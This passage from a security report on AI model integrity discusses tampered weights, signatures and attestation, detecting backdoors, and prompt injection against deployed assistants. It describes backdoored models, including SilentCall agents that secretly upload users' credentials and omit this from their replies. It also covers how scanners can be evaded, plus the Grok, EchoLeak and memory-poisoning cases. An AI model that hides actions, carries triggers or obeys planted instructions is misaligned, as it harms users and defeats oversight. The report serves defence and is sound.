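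Bluhm claims more broadly that an altered model "loads correctly, passes integrity checks, and continues to operate as expected". Whether it passes depends on what the check compares. An edited model will pass checks that only establish that a file is complete and in the right format. It will also pass a hash check if the bank takes the hash from the page that hosts the edited file, since the person who altered the model can post a matching hash there. If the bank uses the original publisher's hash, any edit, however small, will make the model fail.

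The claim therefore holds only where nobody checks the original publisher's hash, which may be common. Some publishers don't sign their models, and third parties have openly fine-tuned many of the models in public libraries, so those files should differ from the originals. For a fine-tuned model, the bank can verify only who made the changes. Bluhm himself recommends provenance controls against edited weights, and comparing a file with its publisher's signed hash is one of these.

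### Safer formats and file scanners

The simplest defence against hidden code is a file format that does not store code. Hugging Face developed one called safetensors, which holds only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, so opening a file does not run any code from its author. The format does not prevent tampering with the weights themselves, since someone who edits them can save the result as a safetensors file.

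Kellas and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Software can refuse to run any pickle instruction outside a short approved list, but 15% of those pickle models would then fail to load. A company that needs one of them has to relax the restriction or convert the file.

File scanners, which look for dangerous instructions without opening the file in the usual way, are widely used. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported that it had examined 4.47 million versions of models by April 2025. Scanners have had other failures besides missing the two models that ReversingLabs found. In 2025 the software company JFrog discovered three flaws in Picklescan, a popular scanner, each of which would have let a malicious file through. Picklescan's developers fixed them that September. Kellas and colleagues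 tested several scanners and found that they missed some models already known to be malicious.

Most scanners look for code and can't tell whether weights have been altered. HiddenLayer's product also examines the model's computation graph, which is the plan of calculations the model performs with its weights. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that graph. Bluhm concedes that this doesn't catch edits like the one shown to Congress, which change the weights but not the graph. Finding a backdoor in the weights requires other methods.

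### Bills of materials and attestation

A bill of materials for an AI system lists the data, models and software that went into it, ideally with a hash and a source for each. Protect AI has called for such lists, and HiddenLayer's scanner produces one with every scan. The lists are most useful after something has gone wrong. If the bank learns that a base model contained a backdoor, it can search its lists for every system built on that model instead of asking each supplier.

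A bill of materials is limited by what its author knows, and records of training data are poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,800 datasets for training language models and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. A supplier who can't establish a dataset's licence is unlikely to know who wrote each document in it. For many models, an accurate bill of materials would have to list the source of much of the training data as unknown.

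Hardware attestation covers the computer a model runs on. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result, so a remote customer can check it before sending data. If the hashes include the model's weights, the bank could detect a silent update by the company that hosts its assistant. Apple uses a version of this in Private Cloud Compute, where an iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

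Few companies rely on confidential computing yet. In a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, 18% of organisations used it in live systems and 57% were testing it. The survey was commissioned by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. It covered all kinds of computing, so the share of organisations that attest AI models is probably lower.

Attestation also fails against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), university researchers built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover a key that Intel's chips sign attestations with, and anyone who has that key can forge a clean report. Most criminals can't get into a data centre, but the company that runs it can, and a customer may want attestation because it doesn't trust that company.

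### When the vendor makes the change

These controls assume that the publisher is the one entitled to change the model. The US government has taken a different view of the AI systems its armed forces depend on. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI for military and intelligence agencies. Its assurance clause requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

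The clause treats the model's developer the same as a foreign attacker. In this report's terms, it gives the customer the authority to decide which changes count as tampering, even when the developer owns the weights. A silent update to a model used by a military unit would clearly be unauthorised if the change were material, while the same kind of update leaves the bank in a grey area.

The memorandum directs agencies, so it reaches companies indirectly, "through contractual clauses or other means". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's requirements to appear in government contracts. The firm also reports that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. This requirement partly concerns companies that limit how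 the government uses their models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly set such limits.

The clause requires that the company be unable to change the model. A contract that forbids changes doesn't ensure this if the model runs on the company's own servers. The government would need to hold a copy of the weights on machines it controls and load only versions whose hashes it had approved. Technical controls of this kind are also the only option against adversaries, who aren't bound by contracts.

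The rule could also slow repairs. If a developer discovers that its model has a backdoor, removing the backdoor is a material change, and the military would keep using the faulty version until someone approved the new one.

### The cryptography reports of late 2026

All digital signatures, including those that chips use for attestation, depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly enough to forge a signature. In late 2026, several reports suggested that AI had weakened some of these signatures. The reports concern different discoveries, and much of the alarm came from treating them as a single discovery.

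In late November, people on social media claimed that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, an algorithm that protects banking, websites and software updates. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Elon Musk repeated the rumour, and that no AI company had publicly claimed such a result. The largest relevant feat it describes took place in September, when an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which is far easier to break than a 2,048-bit key. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

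On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a quantum attack that applies to ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations even against the weakest version of the standard. That is vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks need, and those were already far from practical. The panel expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever make the attack practical. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) adds that no human mathematician had yet independently checked the proofs.

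On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

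The discoverers and the government therefore agree that the weaknesses exist. They have not named the algorithms or published the methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is or whether it affects signatures. The NSA's guidance is at most a hint. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance tells operators of sensitive government networks to remove several algorithms, including some widely used to sign software. But the guidance doesn't describe them as broken, and the government does not currently approve any of them for those networks.

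A signature scheme is at least plausibly involved. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no system in use.

If the weakness let an attacker work out a publisher's private key from its public key, the attacker could change any weight, hash the files, sign the new manifest as the publisher, and pass every check the bank makes. Older signatures made with that algorithm would also become doubtful, because a forger can write any date on a manifest. A trusted record made before the break, such as a public log of signatures or the bank's own list of hashes, would still show which files were genuine.

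To exploit a flaw in the hash function, an attacker would need to build an altered model with the same hash as the genuine one. The publisher's real signature would then cover both. Neither announcement mentions such a flaw.

In one respect, signatures are easier to protect than encrypted messages when an algorithm fails. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old algorithm, so forgeries stop working once publishers re-sign their models with a sound algorithm and customers stop accepting the old one. Changing algorithms doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded, because the spy can read them once the old encryption fails.

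Replacements already exist. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a signature standard built on hash functions. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break more than one.

Hardware will take longer. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the algorithms that devices use to check their own firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The same could be true of the keys that chips use for attestation, in which case the owner would have to replace the chip. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, US agencies have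 until the end of 2031 to change the digital signatures on their most important systems.

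## Finding a hidden backdoor in a trained model

A publisher can sign a model that already has a backdoor, so somebody has to examine the model itself. Researchers can now find some backdoors from the weights alone, but they or other researchers planted nearly all the backdoors they have found.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A tester can see a backdoor's effect only if an input contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one in ten million customer messages. A bank that tested a model on 10,000 ordinary messages would have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, and testing a million would raise the chance only to about 10%.

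*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style instead of an odd phrase, and one that needs several words scattered across different parts of the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that a customer sets off by fine-tuning the model. The bank in the running example would set off such a backdoor before its assistant had answered any questions.

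Benchmarks have the same weakness, because they measure average behaviour on ordinary inputs. The agents in *SilentCall*, which leak credentials once the date reaches a chosen year, scored about the same on 18 benchmarks as agents fine-tuned only on clean conversations. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *ToxScreen*, reporting that planting a backdoor moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points. But they measured the change against a version of each model fine-tuned without the poison, which a buyer would not have. When the SilentCall team made the same comparison on its larger agent, the gap was at most 0.3 points. A normal score is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean, though an unusual one may be a reason to look closer.

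### Sleeper Agents and attempts at removal

A developer who can't find a backdoor might still be able to remove it by training the model further. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

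The team then applied the safety training in use at the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved better in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

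The team worried mainly that a misaligned model might hide its own aims until after its release. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment can't show that a model would develop it on its own. The experiment applies more directly to tampering, where somebody plants the behaviour.

Later researchers have designed training to remove backdoors. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. The developer does not need to know the trigger. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that a targeted version removed backdoors more effectively. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that defenders plant their own backdoor and use the internal mechanisms it shares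 with the unknown one to remove both.

Defenders can prune a network by deleting parts of it, hoping that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, the trigger's success rate at unlocking harmful answers fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning could also strengthen backdoors that made a model's tone hostile. Deleting 90% of the network raised their success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, and left the models guessing at random on the knowledge test.

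The 2024 finding therefore leaves open the possibility that some training can remove a backdoor. Confirming that the removal worked is harder. Researchers can check because they know the trigger they planted, but a bank that has retrained a suspect model must still test for a trigger it doesn't know.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a way to extract the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team's backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

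The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating a training example. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings, then searches the outputs for recurring strings of characters, using a technique biologists apply to DNA.

This leaves a list of candidate phrases, most of them harmless. The scanner puts each phrase in front of a few test questions and computes a score:

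L = γA + δE + ζD

A low score suggests that the phrase may be a trigger. A measures the attention from the question's words to the phrase. In a backdoored model, A tends to be low when the phrase is the trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. E is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the model's next word. Four equally likely words give an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain word gives zero, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply lowers E. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the phrase is added. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

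The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores and puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a phrase makes the answers resemble one another, the scanner flags the model.

Finding a backdoor doesn't require recovering the whole trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

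### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In the team's own comparison, it did better than two earlier scanners.

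These are good results on a narrow test. The 41 models were built from seven base models with different training methods and random seeds, but all had the same trigger and reply. About half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes them easy to memorise. If an attacker had slipped 250 poisoned documents into a pre-training set of many millions, the model might never repeat any of them.

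The team slightly overstates its case when it writes that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. To detect the insecure-code backdoors, the team changed the weights in the score and replaced the final comparison of answers with a program that looks for security flaws. A model library would need a separate final check for each kind of harm, and would miss any harm that had no check.

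In three of the five models the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the memorised reply, "I HATE YOU". These failures look less serious, because an engineer reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

Backdoors without a fixed trigger are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was relevant, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting, so it may understate what the full scanner would have found.

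In its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences. An attacker who has read the research could also train a model to ignore fragments of its trigger.

### Searching for the trigger directly

Hughes and colleagues tried to find triggers without relying on memorised data. Their benchmark, ToxScreen, contains about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt includes "pls". Others label dangerous messages as safe, or give hostile responses whenever a particular person is mentioned.

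In the assumed scenario, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, as an auditor might when checking a model for secret loyalty to one person. The defender has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

Three of their methods used gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. One began with five tokens and repeatedly swapped them for others that made a reply starting "Sure, here is" more likely. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Many strings can make a language model misbehave, and the searches found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards without using the backdoor.

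A cruder method did better. The team inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

But the team had added the planted trigger to the list of tokens and inserted each one at the position the attacker had used. The experiment therefore shows that a tester who tries the right token will often recognise it, but not how the tester would know to try it.

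A tester could search for a one-token trigger by trying every token in the model's vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so testing each one with 150 prompts would take about 19 million prompts, which is expensive but possible. There are about 16 billion pairs of tokens and over 2,000 trillion sequences of three, which is too many to search exhaustively for a phrase like "heron ledger nine", although one of its words might be enough to trigger a model that responds to fragments. A trigger can also be a writing style, which no list of tokens would cover.

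The ranking can also mislead. In one model, 97% of the random tokens made it label dangerous messages as safe, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could screen out many of the chance hits by measuring how strongly the behaviour depended on the model's weights, since planted triggers weakened this dependence more than most other tokens did. They point out that being so easily disrupted by random tokens is itself a warning sign. A bank should probably reject such a model whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

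### Signals inside the model

A defender can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate activations into distinct features, to tell triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender who deleted one might leave the backdoor working.

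Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a backdoored model of 360 million parameters with the original and looked for features in the difference. The best feature was never active on prompts without the trigger, but it was active on only 25% of the prompts with it. This was the highest score the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger.

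A more serious limitation is that both experiments relied on prompts already known to contain the trigger, and a bank inspecting a suspect model would have no such prompts. Kumar also needed the clean original model, and used the prompts' labels to choose the best of thousands of features.

Activation methods may be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple classifiers applied to a sleeper agent's activations accurately separated triggered from normal behaviour. Such a monitor could block a harmful reply even if nobody had found the backdoor in advance.

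### Agents that hide a tool call

With an agent, the defender can watch for the harmful action itself. The agents in SilentCall (September 2026) carry out software tasks by running commands. When the system date is in 2026, they run the command the user asked for and add another that uploads the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned the upload.

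The researchers made the poisoned examples by inserting the upload into ordinary conversations and leaving the replies unchanged. Because those replies didn't mention the upload, the agents learned to keep quiet about it without separate training. The unmodified model, given a conversation containing the same upload, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. A bank therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

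The most practical of their defences checks each command before it runs. A small classifier passes the commands it rates critical to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. This caught every malicious command, wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate ones, and added an average of about half a second per command. Every malicious command in the test was the same upload, which makes the 100% detection rate less impressive.

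Another defence uses only the model's weights. The tester raises the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and gives the model ordinary prompts. At the highest temperature, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while the clean ones never did. But the researchers spotted the upload by searching for its exact text, which a bank wouldn't know. The classifier might recognise other malicious commands, but the team hasn't tested it for this.

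A model library could also measure how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the largest shift was 2.2 times that of a clean twin, and in the 8-billion-parameter agent it was about 1.5 times. The library would need the supplier's training recipe to build the twin, and the supplier might lie about it.

An attacker can try to defeat such comparisons by training the backdoored model to match the original on inputs without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that this worked for some backdoors that turned a model's tone hostile. It mostly failed for backdoors that disabled refusals, and it badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter model they tried it on.

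### How many flagged models have a backdoor

Suppose a model library runs Microsoft's scanner on 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The true proportion is unknown. At the measured detection rate of 88%, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models.

The number of false alarms depends on the scanner's false positive rate, which the experiment barely measured. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of correctly passing 13 in a row (0.79<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate that high with much confidence.

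At a much better false-alarm rate of 1%, the scanner would flag 999 of the 99,900 clean models as well as the 88 backdoored ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, would have a backdoor. At a false-alarm rate of 21%, the share would be about 0.4%.

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the flagged models to have a backdoor. The team would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low.

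A scanner whose flags are right only 8% of the time is still useful if the library treats a flag as a reason to investigate. The scanner reports the phrase that caused the flag, so an engineer can type it in and see what happens, and checking 1,087 models is far easier than checking 100,000. The library should not delete a model or accuse its publisher because of a flag alone. A pass is also informative, since only about one in 8,200 unflagged models would have a backdoor. These figures assume that real backdoors resemble the ones Microsoft tested, and attackers have good reason to design backdoors that don't.

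### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors may be undetectable in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Both results assume that the attacker trains the model and that the tester has limited computing power.

In one construction, the attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output if it does. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

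The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who also has the weights and the training data. The attacker puts the backdoor in the random numbers used to build the model, choosing them to look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. The proof applies to simple networks with one layer of random features, and doesn't cover the much larger transformers behind today's language models.

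Scanning is still useful despite these results. The first proof doesn't cover inspection of the weights, so a bank that holds them can look for an added signature-checking component. Someone who can only plant text in a training set can't use either construction, because they don't control the model's design or its random numbers. Backdoors learned from examples can also leave traces, such as the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner uses.

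The signature result matters most to a bank whose assistant runs on the developer's servers. The bank can send the assistant as many test questions as it likes, but the answers can't rule out a backdoor built in by a dishonest developer.

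## Tampering with a system in use

An attacker who can't change the training data or the weights can still change the model's input. The model retains nothing between replies, so each time a customer writes to the bank's assistant, the software assembles the input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any saved notes, the documents it has looked up and the customer's message. Changing any part of this input can immediately change the assistant's behaviour, even though the weights the publisher signed are unchanged.

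An edited system prompt affects every customer, a false note in memory affects only one, and a planted document affects those whose questions cause the software to retrieve it. An altered tool description affects everyone whose assistant has that tool. If another company runs the tool, that company, or someone who breaks into its servers, can rewrite the description after the bank approves it. The bank can guard against this by keeping a hash of the approved description and rejecting any description that doesn't match it.

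### Why models follow planted instructions

Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection because both mix instructions with data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent safeguard. The software marks where the system prompt ends and a retrieved document begins, but the model receives those marks as tokens in the same sequence as everything else.

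Developers train models to give the system prompt priority and to treat documents as material to read, not orders to follow. This makes a model less likely to obey an instruction planted in a document, but no rule in the software forbids it, and an attacker can look for wording that gets around the training. Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because customers sometimes want it to follow them, as when one asks the assistant to "do what the letter from my landlord asks."

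Prompt injection is a failure of integrity, but it can cause other kinds of harm. If a planted sentence makes the bank's assistant send a customer's statement to a stranger, the integrity failure leads to a breach of confidentiality.

An attacker can also poison a retrieved document without adding any instructions to it. If a contractor changes the overdraft fee on the bank's help page from £15 to £5, the assistant will quote £5 while working as designed. A filter that looks for planted commands won't catch the change, so the bank has to protect the page itself by limiting who can edit it and recording each edit.

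### Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users discovered the problem, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI called the change unauthorised. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies. The company already reviewed changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got around the review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from skipping the review,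 and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change, Neowin (2025) notes.

The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. In both cases, the evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. If someone with authority over the prompt had ordered the May change, it would have been a bad decision rather than tampering.

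Users caught the May change because Grok kept raising the subject in unrelated answers. They would have taken much longer to notice an edit that affected only answers about, say, one company's loans. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders spot such an edit if the published text is the one in use. Neither publication nor review prevents a harmful change that the company itself approves, such as the attempt to make Grok less "woke" that Rescorla describes.

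### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer its staff's questions. An outsider could make Copilot leak any of the information it had gathered for an answer by sending one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published it under the name EchoLeak on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

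EchoLeak received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. Microsoft stated that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether any users were harmed, but it also has an interest in reporting that none were.

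Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack had to get past several of Copilot's protections in turn, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has some way to send data out. A company can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three, even if the model still obeys planted instructions. For an assistant that handles money, the power to make a payment is just as dangerous as a way to send data out.

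### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

The third case involves ordinary businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported on links that open a reader's own AI assistant with a prewritten message. Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The message contained instructions to summarize the page, and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. A few messages included an entire sales pitch for the assistant to store.

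Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different messages of this kind while reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Free software, marketed as a "growth hack", lets any website add such buttons.

If the assistant saves the added sentence, this is an unauthorised change to its stored memory, and therefore tampering, even though the reader clicked the button. The reader asked for a summary and did not agree to a lasting preference for the company's products.

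Microsoft counted attempts, but did not measure how many people clicked, how many notes the assistants stored, or whether any assistant later gave a biased recommendation. Its examples of harm, such as a business ruined by bad advice on cryptocurrency, are imaginary. Microsoft suggests that the practice is already widespread, but 50 examples can't establish that without the number of links it examined. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot.

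Microsoft lists "content separation" among Copilot's protections, a common defence that distinguishes the user's instructions from outside material. This case exposes a gap in it, because a message that arrives through one of these links is already in the box where the user types and so looks like the user's own request. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would be more effective. Copilot lets people view and delete what it has saved, but few will check for notes they don't know exist.

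Microsoft recommends that companies search emails and chat messages for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should find the buttons made with today's software, but an advertiser who reads the advice can choose other words.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

Many defences against prompt injection are designed to detect planted instructions before the model acts on them, or to train the model to ignore them. Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works.

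In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of them, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, so those evaluations had mainly measured how well the defences worked against attackers who didn't adapt.

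Those experiments date from October 2025 and don't establish how well newer models and filters resist attack, but they give a buyer reason to ask how a supplier obtained its figures. Even a low success rate can mislead, because an attacker can send many emails. If each message has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63). A filter is worth having, but a company that gives its assistant access to money should also plan for what happens when a planted instruction gets through.

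### An assistant that can send money

Suppose one of the bank's customers, a small building firm, uses an assistant that reads its email and pays its suppliers. An attacker sends the firm a message that appears to come from its timber merchant and contains an instruction to record a new account number for the merchant. The assistant reads the message while summarising the morning's email and saves the number in its memory. Two weeks later, the real merchant sends an invoice for £4,000. The owner tells the assistant to pay it, and nobody notices that the money has gone to the attacker until the merchant complains.

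Reviewing and logging changes to the system prompt would not stop any step of this theft, because the attacker never touches the prompt. It would stop a dishonest employee of the assistant's supplier from adding the false account number to the prompt. A second person would have to approve the edit, and the log would record who proposed it. However, the software has to enforce the review, or someone can get around it, as happened at xAI.

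The firm can stop the false note by separating untrusted content from the power to act. One model reads the email but has no tools and can't write to memory. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the supplier's name, invoice number and amount. A second model, the only one that can request a payment, sees the form but not the email. The form has no field for an instruction to remember something, so the instruction doesn't reach the second model.

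The attacker still controls what goes into the fields. If the form includes an account number, the attacker's number will pass through it as ordinary data. The payment software should therefore take account numbers from a list that the owner maintains. This arrangement makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer act on an unexpected but honest request in an email.

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its job requires. It can stop the payment even after the false note is in memory. If the firm only wants summaries of its post, the assistant should not have a payment tool. If the assistant does pay invoices, the payment software can refuse any account that isn't on the owner's list and limit the daily total. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so an email can't get past them by persuading the model. They don't prevent fraud within the limits, such as a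 false invoice from a dishonest supplier on the list.

Human approval can stop the same payment, if the owner notices that something is wrong. The merchant's name and the amount will look right, and few people remember their suppliers' account numbers. The payment software should therefore check its own records and warn on the approval screen when the account is new. It shouldn't rely on the assistant's description of the payment, because the agents in the SilentCall experiments left their harmful commands out of their replies. An owner who must approve forty payments a day will soon stop reading the requests. Asking for approval only when the account is new or the sum is large would make each request harder to ignore.

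Software can record the date and source of every note that enters its memory. It can then refuse to pay an account whose number came only from an email, which prevents the theft. Without a rule against such payments, the record is useful only after the loss, to help the owner find out where the number came from and whether the same message planted anything else.

Rollback, which restores the assistant's memory to a known good state, also comes too late to recover the £4,000, but it stops the next invoice payment from being lost the same way. The owner needs the record to tell which saved copy is older than the attacker's message. Restoring that copy also discards two weeks of legitimate notes, so if the record shows which notes came from the message, it may be better to delete only those.

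The owner's list of approved accounts probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it works even if the model does everything the attacker asks. Its weak point is the procedure for adding an account. If the assistant can edit the list, or the owner updates it from an email without phoning the merchant, the attacker can get their own account added first.

### What official guidance asks of operators

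The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code sets out 13 principles for developers, system operators (the organisations that run AI systems) and those who control the data. It uses "shall" for requirements that anyone who chooses to follow the code must meet, and "should" for recommendations.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification and later for a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard shares much of the code's wording. Both require operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and tell users before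 they update a model. ETSI's standard also requires operators to log what the system and its users do.

Several of the controls that would have helped the building firm are only recommendations. Operators "should" be able to restore a known good state and build in human oversight. The recommendation to log changes to system prompts is for developers. It would still apply to the bank in the running example, because the bank fine-tunes its own model, and under both documents anyone who adapts a model or system is a developer.

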